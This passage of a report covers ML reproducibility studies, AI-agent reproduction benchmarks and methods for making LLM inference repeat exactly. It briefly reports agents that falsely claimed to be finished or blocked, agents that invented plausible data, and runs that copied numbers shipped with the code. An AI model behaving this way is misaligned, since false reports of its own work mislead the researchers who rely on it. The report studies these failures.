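| Data | Unspecified subset of a dataset | 1 | 1 |
| Results | Results presented in a form that is hard to compare | 2 | 1 |
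| Resources | No access to the necessary hardware or software | 1 | 1 |

Data problems were most consistently associated with failure, in 13 of 14 cases. The team also fitted a logistic regression to predict from the 20 problem types whether they had reproduced a paper. The two most negative weights, meaning those that pointed most strongly towards failure, were for mismatched datasets (−1.00) and undescribed splits (−0.82). Exact arithmetic would not help with either, because a team reproducing the paper would still be computing on different data.

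The regression adds little because it fitted 20 variables to only 22 papers, and the team measured its 91% accuracy on those same papers. The counts are better evidence, but still weak. If mismatched datasets were unrelated to failure, all five cases would fall among the 11 unreproduced papers about 2% of the time. For the four undescribed splits, the figure is about 5%. With 20 types examined, one or two patterns that strong could be due to chance.

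Unspecified seeds had the second-largest weight, 0.88, but it was positive, and Gundersen and colleagues reproduced all four papers with this problem at least in part. Their listing it among the three most significant problems therefore doesn't mean that missing seeds caused failures. Leaving out a seed presumably doesn't make a paper easier to reproduce either. More likely, the weight is positive because a team usually notices a missing seed when it has code to read, and papers with code mostly succeeded. The same bias affects the finding that badly documented code does no harm, since it rests largely on comparing papers with imperfect code to papers with none.

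Nobody could have repeated the experiments in these four cases digit for digit, because the original random choices were lost, but at least some of each paper's conclusions held up. The experiments on training the same network twice showed that new seeds usually change a result at least as much as rounding does.

The 20 types include neither rounding nor a failure to describe the hardware, so the team's statement that computing infrastructure is unimportant for reproducibility has little support.

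### Identical results and consistent ones

The team finished 119 of the 345 experiments in the 22 papers. They called a result identical if it was outcome reproducible and consistent if it was only analysis reproducible. The counts below come from the percentages published for each paper.

| What the authors shared | Finished | Identical | Consistent | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 45 | 9 | 11 | 25 |
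| Data only | 74 | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 119 | 27 | 34 | 58 |

If exact repetition were the standard, 23% of the finished experiments would pass instead of 51%. That standard would accept 27 results and reject 34 others that supported the original conclusions. The 27 identical results came from only four papers. Seventeen were from a single 2012 paper whose authors had shared no code, and six were from a 2014 paper on clustering, a method of sorting data points into groups.

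Exact arithmetic would have made few of the 34 consistent results identical to the originals. The team wrote its own programs for 23 of them, so it had no original calculation to repeat. The other 11 came from papers with shared code, and exact arithmetic might have made some of those identical if the seeds and software had also been the same.

The same gap between the two standards appears in computational physics. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, tried to reproduce 111 papers. Only six reproductions were graded an exact match, but 91% of those that could be graded were at least qualitatively right. The reproduced values differed from 571 published numbers by a median of 0.9%.

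The table of experiments also limits how many failures rounding could explain. In the 33 failed experiments in the data-only group, the team's program differed from the original in unknown ways. The other 25 failures came from two papers, 24 of them from one whose authors had shared incomplete code. Every experiment the team finished for that paper failed, and rounding is an unlikely reason because it usually moves results a little in either direction.

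The paper with 24 failures also changes the comparison between papers with and without shared code. Among finished experiments, 44% supported the original when code was shared and 55% when it was not. Excluding that paper raises the shared-code figure to 20 out of 21.

### The time limit and the age of the papers

The 40-hour limit is probably the study's largest weakness as a measure of what is reproducible. Twelve of the 22 papers reached it, and the team also recorded 40 hours when an experiment needed more computing power than they had. Of the 11 papers they did not reproduce, seven reached the limit, two gave too little information, one had missing code, and one failed after the team had finished all its experiments. The team judged four of the seven to be failures after finishing eight of their combined 62 experiments. With another 40 hours, some would probably have become partial successes,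 which require only one matching experiment.

The limit also makes some of the successes look more complete than they are. One paper counts as fully reproduced based on one experiment out of ten, and another based on four out of 18.

The age of the papers also matters, because they predate large language models and documentation habits have changed since 2016. If more authors now share working code, fewer attempts will fail for lack of information, and differences in seeds and arithmetic could make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

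### Raff's 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), an earlier and larger study, used much more generous rules. Raff tried to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

That is almost twice the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues achieved without code, but the two figures measure different things. Raff had no time limit, and one reproduction took four and a half years of on-and-off work. Raff also chose papers out of personal interest, many of them for a software library, and wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Careful authors may have been more likely to reply, which could explain part of that gap, but many of the messages asked for details that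 the papers lacked.

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up. For comparisons between algorithms, 90% of the published rankings had to match, and as a last resort a score within 10% of the original was enough. A tolerance that wide would hide nearly all the effects of rounding on benchmark scores.

Of 26 features Raff recorded for each paper, ten were significantly related to success. The strongest was readability, measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Stating the model's settings also helped. Naming the exact hardware made no significant difference, and neither did the authors' release of code, which Raff had not used. He did not record why individual attempts failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives the authors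 had not worked out, and missing settings. He rarely suspected that a published result was false.

### How far shared code goes

Sharing has become much more common. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The team, which includes Gundersen, then applied the success rates from the 30-paper study. In 2024 another 27% of papers had open data but no code, which gives

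0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

as the estimated share of reproducible papers, up from 28% in 2014.

This estimate is weaker than it looks, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that rates measured on groups of seven and 15 highly cited papers hold for every conference and year. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, not whether the code was complete or worked. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers in a 2022 reproducibility challenge completely reproduced 18 of 28 papers (64%) that came with code and data. The rate of full successes in the 30-paper study was 71%.

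Released code often covers only part of a paper. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Eighty-seven had released code, but only eight had code that the agent could match to every result it traced. Most of the 609 discrepancies it reported were missing code or differences between a paper's description and its code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the more serious findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong. Papers can still be reproduced from incomplete code, and attempts in the 30-paper study usually succeeded when some code was available, but the team reproducing the work has to guess at what is missing.

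Coakley and colleagues checked for seven items needed to repeat a calculation exactly, including the hardware and the software versions, and found all seven in only 1.7% of the 2024 papers.

### Reproductions by AI agents

Reproducing a paper by hand takes days or weeks, so teams have begun to give the work to AI agents. In an early study whose results are now out of date, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on rebuilding 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21.0% of the available marks. On three of the papers, the best attempts by machine-learning doctoral students and graduates earned 41.4%. The agents often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem that couldn't be solved. By August 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) had reported that a 27-billion-parameter model trained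 for this work did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on new replication tasks.

CORE-Bench tests agents on an easier task, running the authors' own code and reporting the output. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024, and recent models have effectively solved the benchmark. Siegel and colleagues built it from 90 papers they had already reproduced, leaving out any whose results varied much between runs. They ran each paper's code three times, and only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that involved randomness. An agent's failure on CORE-Bench is therefore almost no evidence about rounding, because the selection removed the papers in which rounding would matter.

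Of the benchmarks, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating numerical causes. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one result to reproduce and how close an agent had to come to it. Each of four agents tried every paper once. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and at most 15% of those without code. The researchers left out the strongest commercial models because of their cost, so these rates understate what agents can do.

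Salunkhe and colleagues then had a language model sort the 400 runs by outcome.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
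| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Only the 76 runs in the top row, about a quarter of the failed runs that received a label, could have failed because of rounding. The researchers say they cannot separate the agents' mistakes from variation in seeds and hardware in these runs, because no person repeated the papers on the same machines. The true share is therefore at most about a quarter, and probably much lower. In 37 of the 76 runs, the agent had to train the model first, which introduces a new seed as well as new rounding. In another 24, the authors had released the trained model. For seven papers, though, the released files gave a different setting from the one in the article, which exact arithmetic would not fix.

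*PaperDoctor* (2026) found far more mismatches among papers that ICML had singled out for presentation. Agents ran 132 of 167 planned reproductions, but only 19 matched the published number. Seeds, settings, agent mistakes and rounding could each account for some of the other 113. Across all the papers in the study, including some written by AI, the agents never got as far as a command for 47% of the plans, usually because the code came with too little information about how to run it.

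Researchers who sorted failures by cause again found mostly problems with data and documentation. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol that checked 2,190 claims in 20 papers. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims and came close on another 3.5%. The paper attributes 59.8% of the 420 claims that were not reproduced to problems with data, 11.4% to the agent's own errors, 11.2% to analyses that were not fully specified, and 6.7% to substitutes for unavailable software.

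In the physical sciences, agents caused many of the failures. *PRBench* (2026) reports that agents reproducing physics papers sometimes invented plausible data or made decisive mistakes in turning a method into code. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports that the agents' most common faults were leaving procedures unfinished and departing from the published method. These failures are not evidence that a paper is irreproducible.

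In the summer of 2026, in the largest effort so far, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that at least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and every claim held up in 266. In 23%, at least one claim was refuted or in dispute, although some of the refutations were wrong. Confirmed faults that exact arithmetic would not fix included a flawed theorem, a formula that differed between an article and its code, and an evaluation distorted by the blank tokens that pad short texts to a standard length.

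Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. Rounding may have contributed to some of the conflicts, but the rules also allowed much larger differences. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers' guide, let agents replace a commercial model with a similar open one and run a reduced version of an experiment if the full one was infeasible. The guide's sample entry records a score of 0.841 against a published 0.843 as a successful reproduction.

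## Making inference repeat exactly: methods, costs and limits

In the 30-paper study and its successors, most reproductions counted as successes if they came close to the original results. Since 2025, several groups have built software for a stricter standard: the same request must return the same text every time. Some systems fix the order in which the processor adds numbers, some make the rounding errors too small to matter, and one checks the text after the model writes it.

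### Fixing the order of addition

Most operations in a language model treat each number separately, so the batch size does not affect them. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, however, add up long lists of numbers. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for these operations so that the additions behind a given result always happen in the same order, however many requests share the batch. They call this property batch invariance.

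Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which keeps their typical size steady from layer to layer. For a list of d numbers, the usual version computes

xᵢ × wᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d),

where the weights wᵢ come from training. Rounding can vary in the sum of squares. An ordinary kernel splits that sum between cores when the batch is small, but the batch-invariant kernel never does. As a result, some cores sit idle, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

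In matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. The kernel divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one core, so no sum is split between cores. A 1,024 by 1,024 result contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large processor busy. An ordinary kernel would split the sums or switch to an instruction for smaller tiles, which may add in a different order. Thinking Machines instead used one configuration for every shape.

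Attention is harder because its sums run over the whole text so far. A server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the model is processing 48 new tokens with 80 already in the cache. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is cached and it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks, and the order of addition changes. The batch-invariant version adds the new tokens to the cache before the kernel runs, so the layout is the same either way.

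For long texts, each attention sum must also be split between cores. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to how many cores would otherwise be idle, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines fixes the size of each piece, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever else the processor is doing.

With these kernels, the Feynman prompt produced the same text in all 1,000 runs. This result holds for one type of processor and one version of the software. Another processor might produce different text, but that text would also be the same in every run.

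### Getting the same answer on different processors

NVIDIA's processors multiply small matrices in circuits called tensor cores, and the company does not fully document how these circuits round. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding by experiment. To find which products a tensor core adds first, they gave one group of products large values that cancelled to zero and gave the others tiny values. If the result matched that of a run in which the whole group was zero, the circuit must have added up that group before adding the rest.

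On the A100, a tensor core adds the first eight of 16 products to the running total and then adds the other eight. On the H100, it adds all 16 in one step and keeps one more bit of precision. Each circuit is deterministic, but the two can give different results for the same inputs.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the parameters for matrix multiplication in BF16, converts each matrix to FP32 just before use, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. It does not change the order of addition. Storing the parameters in BF16 doesn't affect repeatability, because each parameter rounds to the same value every time. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in the team's tests.

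LayerCast makes changed tokens rare but cannot rule them out, since a tiny numerical difference can still change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Cooper and colleagues used LayerCast and still found different text for up to 0.51% of problems on different processors. LayerCast is also slow, because the processor has to read a full FP32 copy of each matrix from memory every time it uses that matrix.

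Their own system, ReproFuse, also computes in FP32 but fixes the order of addition. It avoids tensor cores and uses an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction, whose result the IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies to the last bit. The kernel divides the work according to the shape of the matrices alone, whereas many other kernels come from an automatic search that times several configurations and keeps the fastest. When the researchers ran such a search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, it picked the same configuration on all three processors for only three of nine shapes.

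In seven test multiplications, ReproFuse gave bitwise identical results on all three processors, while LayerCast did so in none. The researchers then ran three models on four tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, every response had the same text on every processor. In the twelfth, the text of the response to one of 1,319 mathematics questions differed, though the final answer was the same. The text differed because two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100 but scores about four millionths apart on the other processors. This discrepancy came from the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

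ReproFuse is therefore exact for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic, and nearly exact for whole answers. The evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters running on single processors from one manufacturer. *Verde* (2025) applies a similar approach to more operations. Its software library controls the order of arithmetic on different hardware so that one party can check another's work.

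### Checking the text after the model has written it

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. *LLM-42* describes a server that avoids this by generating tokens as usual, then checking the ones that have to be repeatable and replacing any that fail.

Suppose the first token of an answer is settled and the server has generated three more in ordinary mixed batches. A checking pass takes all four tokens as input and computes at once which token should follow each. The pass always has the same shape, so it adds numbers in the same order. If its results match the three new tokens, the server releases them, along with one more that the check produced. If the second of the three doesn't match, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the check's version, discards the third, and continues from there.

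The server also overwrites the cached intermediate results with those from the check. Otherwise, small differences in the cache could change a later token even if all the earlier tokens had matched.

The method works because changed tokens are rare and because checking many tokens at once is much faster than generating them one by one. More than half of the requests in the researchers' tests never needed a correction. Short checks use the processor inefficiently, but long ones waste more work when a token fails. The server regenerated 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. The researchers therefore check short stretches of several requests together.

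*LLM-42* makes output repeatable only on one type of processor. The prototype also pauses all other requests during a check and cannot reuse cached text between requests, which commercial servers often do to save time.

Badash and colleagues wrote a program that imitates tensor cores on an ordinary CPU, so an auditor who knows which processor a company used can repeat its multiplications without owning that processor. The program matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random pairs of small matrices.

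### Measured costs

| Method | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Time for 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 55 seconds, later 42, against 26 normally |
| Batch-invariant mode of SGLang | Tokens per second in eight workloads | 24% to 36% fewer than normal |
| Batch-invariant mode of SGLang | Tokens per second when one request in 11 must repeat | 415, against 931 normally |
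| LLM-42 | The same | 911, against 931 normally |
| ReproFuse | Time for a whole test | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| Hawkeye | Time to multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 on a CPU | 41 to 53 seconds |

Estimates of how much batch invariance slows computation vary widely. Thinking Machines lost about 20% of matrix multiplication speed with its kernels, while *LLM-42* reports a 63% loss with the same kernels at their peak rate. Thinking Machines had not optimised the kernels, and they do not use some hardware features that NVIDIA's library uses.

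LLM-42 has the greatest advantage when only a small share of requests must be repeatable, such as one in 11. When every request had to be repeatable, it was still faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in seven of the eight workloads, but 6% slower in the other.

Hawkeye is practical only for occasional audits. At the speed in the table, the matrix multiplications for one 1,000-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model would take Hawkeye about an hour and a half. It also covers only matrix multiplication. The researchers tested it against kernels they wrote themselves, so an auditor would still need to know how a company's kernels divide up the work.

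### What vLLM and SGLang offer

Researchers do not have to write these kernels themselves. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, each include a batch-invariant mode that is off by default.

vLLM users turn the feature on by changing one setting. As of late 2026, vLLM's documentation still describes it as beta and warns that it may be slower. The documentation once listed only NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 as supported, but it now includes older NVIDIA processors such as the A100, as well as processors from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested the feature on models from 0.3 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which are among the largest open-weight models. When several processors share a model, the feature also fixes the order in which they combine their partial totals, except for a few unusual data sizes.

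SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option that chooses a suitable attention kernel for the user's processor. One of the kernels, FlashInfer, does not support SGLang's prefix caching in this mode.

vLLM's batch invariance does not work perfectly on all hardware. A developer's 2026 blog post, *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes a vLLM test that generates text in two ways, one token at a time and in groups of four. With batch invariance on, the two texts should always match. The test passed on other hardware but sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4. Before starting a long experiment, a researcher who relies on batch invariance should run a few prompts alone and then in a large batch, and compare the results.

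Both programs can also repeat answers that involve random sampling. For each token in the vocabulary, the software generates a random number gᵢ from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature T, and adds it to the token's score sᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest sᵢ + T × gᵢ.

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The same seed produces the same random numbers, so the same scores always lead to the same token.

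### What exact repetition makes possible

Exact repetition is most useful for finding bugs, and companies can use it in the automatic tests they run after each software change. For example, Cooper and colleagues found a date in a model's prompt template. Its effect would have been easy to miss in ordinary BF16 inference, where many answers already differed between processors, but it stood out where the answers would otherwise have matched.

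Exact repetition also lets other researchers re-run a paper's evaluation and get the same answers. They need the same model, prompts, settings, seeds and software version, and usually the same type of processor. If their score differs, at least one of these must be different, and they can compare the two sets of answers to find the first token that changed.

Exact repetition can also help auditors verify claims about a model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, compares AI models to open-source software. Several open-source projects let anyone rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result is identical to the version people download. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a model by reading its trillion parameters, so the only available audit is to confirm that the stated inputs produce the stated output. Hatta is mainly concerned with training, which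 is much harder to repeat than inference. Repeatable inference lets an auditor confirm that a published model produced a particular answer, but not that the developer trained the model on the claimed data.

### Checking what a provider runs

Companies that host the same open-weight model do not always run it the same way. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of Kimi K2 hosts in which some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on measures of software tool use. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

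If the arithmetic repeated exactly everywhere, a customer could check a company's answers by running the same model on a trusted machine and looking for any difference. But companies use different processors and kernels, so even an honest company's answers can differ from the trusted machine's. DiFR measures whether the differences are larger than rounding would produce.

The company and the customer first agree on a seed. The customer then runs the company's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position, using the same random numbers. If the tokens match, the position scores zero. If the trusted copy would have chosen token v but the company returned token c, the position scores

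(s_v + T × g_v) − (s_c + T × g_c),

which is how far the company's token fell short of winning. Rounding usually changes a token only when the two totals are almost equal, so it produces small scores. A different model or a faulty sampling program produces larger ones. The customer averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from setups known to be honest.

When companies ran the model as agreed, over 98% of the tokens matched. After 300 tokens, DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a copy run as agreed from one compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as storing the attention cache in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

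The test is weaker when honest setups vary a lot. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the researchers defined the normal range by combining results from A100 and H200 processors, and their standard score then could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the customer and the company used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Numerical noise therefore lets a dishonest company hide some small changes, and repeatable arithmetic would make them harder to hide.

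DiFR requires a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only for open-weight models. If the hosting company doesn't let users set a seed, they can send requests at temperature zero, which uses no random numbers. DiFR would help determine whether hosting companies gave different labels because of rounding or because they were running different versions of the model, a question Higton and colleagues could only partly answer.

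### A repeatable run is still one draw

Exact repetition does not fix data leakage, restore a withdrawn hosted model, or show how much a result could have varied.

If a model that samples its answers at random has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points across runs.

If a laboratory runs the test with one seed and scores 66%, exact arithmetic lets everybody else get 66% with that seed, even though the model's average score is 60%. Ten more runs with the same seed would all give 66%, so a researcher who calculated an error bar from them would get zero, although the true uncertainty would be unchanged. With ordinary kernels, the ten scores would probably have differed, which would at least have warned the researcher that the result was unstable.

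Rounding is a poor way to measure that uncertainty, though, because the amount of variation depends on how busy the server is. On a quiet machine, ten runs might be identical even with ordinary kernels. Running the test with ten different seeds is more reliable, and it still works when the arithmetic is repeatable. If researchers publish the seeds, others can repeat each run exactly and also see how much the scores vary. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single run, but not a reason to avoid repeatable arithmetic.

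Yuan and colleagues warn, conversely, that researchers who ignore numerical variation risk severely overestimating a model's uncertainty, because the spread in their scores combines the model's own variation with the effects of rounding. This seems unlikely to matter much when the runs already use different seeds. Rounding then mostly replaces one random answer with another about equally likely one, which changes individual scores but hardly changes their spread. It matters more with greedy decoding, where all the variation comes from rounding.

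### The case against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) argues more broadly against deterministic inference. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and the paper claims that researchers who look at only one misjudge the model in four ways. They reward models for memorising a benchmark, overlook abilities that appear only over several attempts, miss alternative lines of reasoning, and underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous answers. The paper proposes that researchers aim for a stable distribution of answers instead of identical ones.

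Its first claim draws on the history of GLUE, a set of nine language tests combined into a single score. Models reached human level within about two years, but later studies found that many relied on superficial patterns in the questions and did much worse when the wording changed.

To test whether deterministic inference has a similar effect, the researchers gave 17 models four of the GLUE tests, along with three reworded versions of each. They measured robustness as

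(average accuracy on the three reworded versions) / (accuracy on the original).

They compared a single greedy answer with the majority vote of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. The vote was more robust for almost every model and test. For Claude, the ratio was 0.85 to 0.91 with voting and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding.

The experiment compares one answer with a majority vote over ten. Both methods could run on either kind of kernel, so it does not test deterministic inference. Part of the vote's advantage probably comes from voting itself, which tends to cancel out occasional mistakes. With batch-invariant kernels and ten fixed seeds, the vote would come out the same every time and keep its advantage. The lesson from GLUE doesn't fit well either. Those models did badly on reworded questions because they had learned superficial patterns, and less repeatable arithmetic would not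 have changed that.

The claim about safety is the strongest of the four. As with the rarer birthplace in the Feynman test, a tester who looks at one answer will probably miss a dangerous one that the model rarely gives. But this is a reason to sample many answers, and once a tester finds a dangerous one, exact repetition lets them use the seed to reproduce and study it. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that attackers benefit too, because an attack that works once will keep working.

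The paper calls deterministic modes indispensable for debugging, for testing whether a software change has broken something, and for exact on-policy reinforcement learning. But it objects to making them the default for evaluating and running models.

Thinking Machines published their post four months before *Stochastic CHAOS*, so it answers a related view but is not a direct reply. They reject as "defeatism" the temptation to tolerate small numerical differences because language models are already probabilistic. They argue that engineers can find and remove the causes of these differences, and that some of the differences are real bugs. Their reinforcement learning experiment supports this, since the uncorrected run collapsed when the training and serving programs computed slightly different probabilities.

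Thinking Machines has the better argument about variation from rounding. Random sampling already provides the variety that *Stochastic CHAOS* values, and researchers can control, measure and repeat it. Rounding variation depends on other people's requests and has none of these advantages. *Stochastic CHAOS* is right that one greedy answer is a poor measure of a model, but the Thinking Machines post does not claim otherwise, and repeatable kernels also work with sampling.

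The extra time it takes is a better reason not to make exact repetition the default. In the test by Thinking Machines, the improved kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A laboratory could make 100 ordinary runs in the time it takes to make 62 exact ones, and the average of 62 runs has a standard error about 27% larger than the average of 100. A laboratory that only wants to know a model's average score should use the ordinary kernels and more seeds. If it needs to find out why its score differs from someone else's, the exact runs are worth the extra time.
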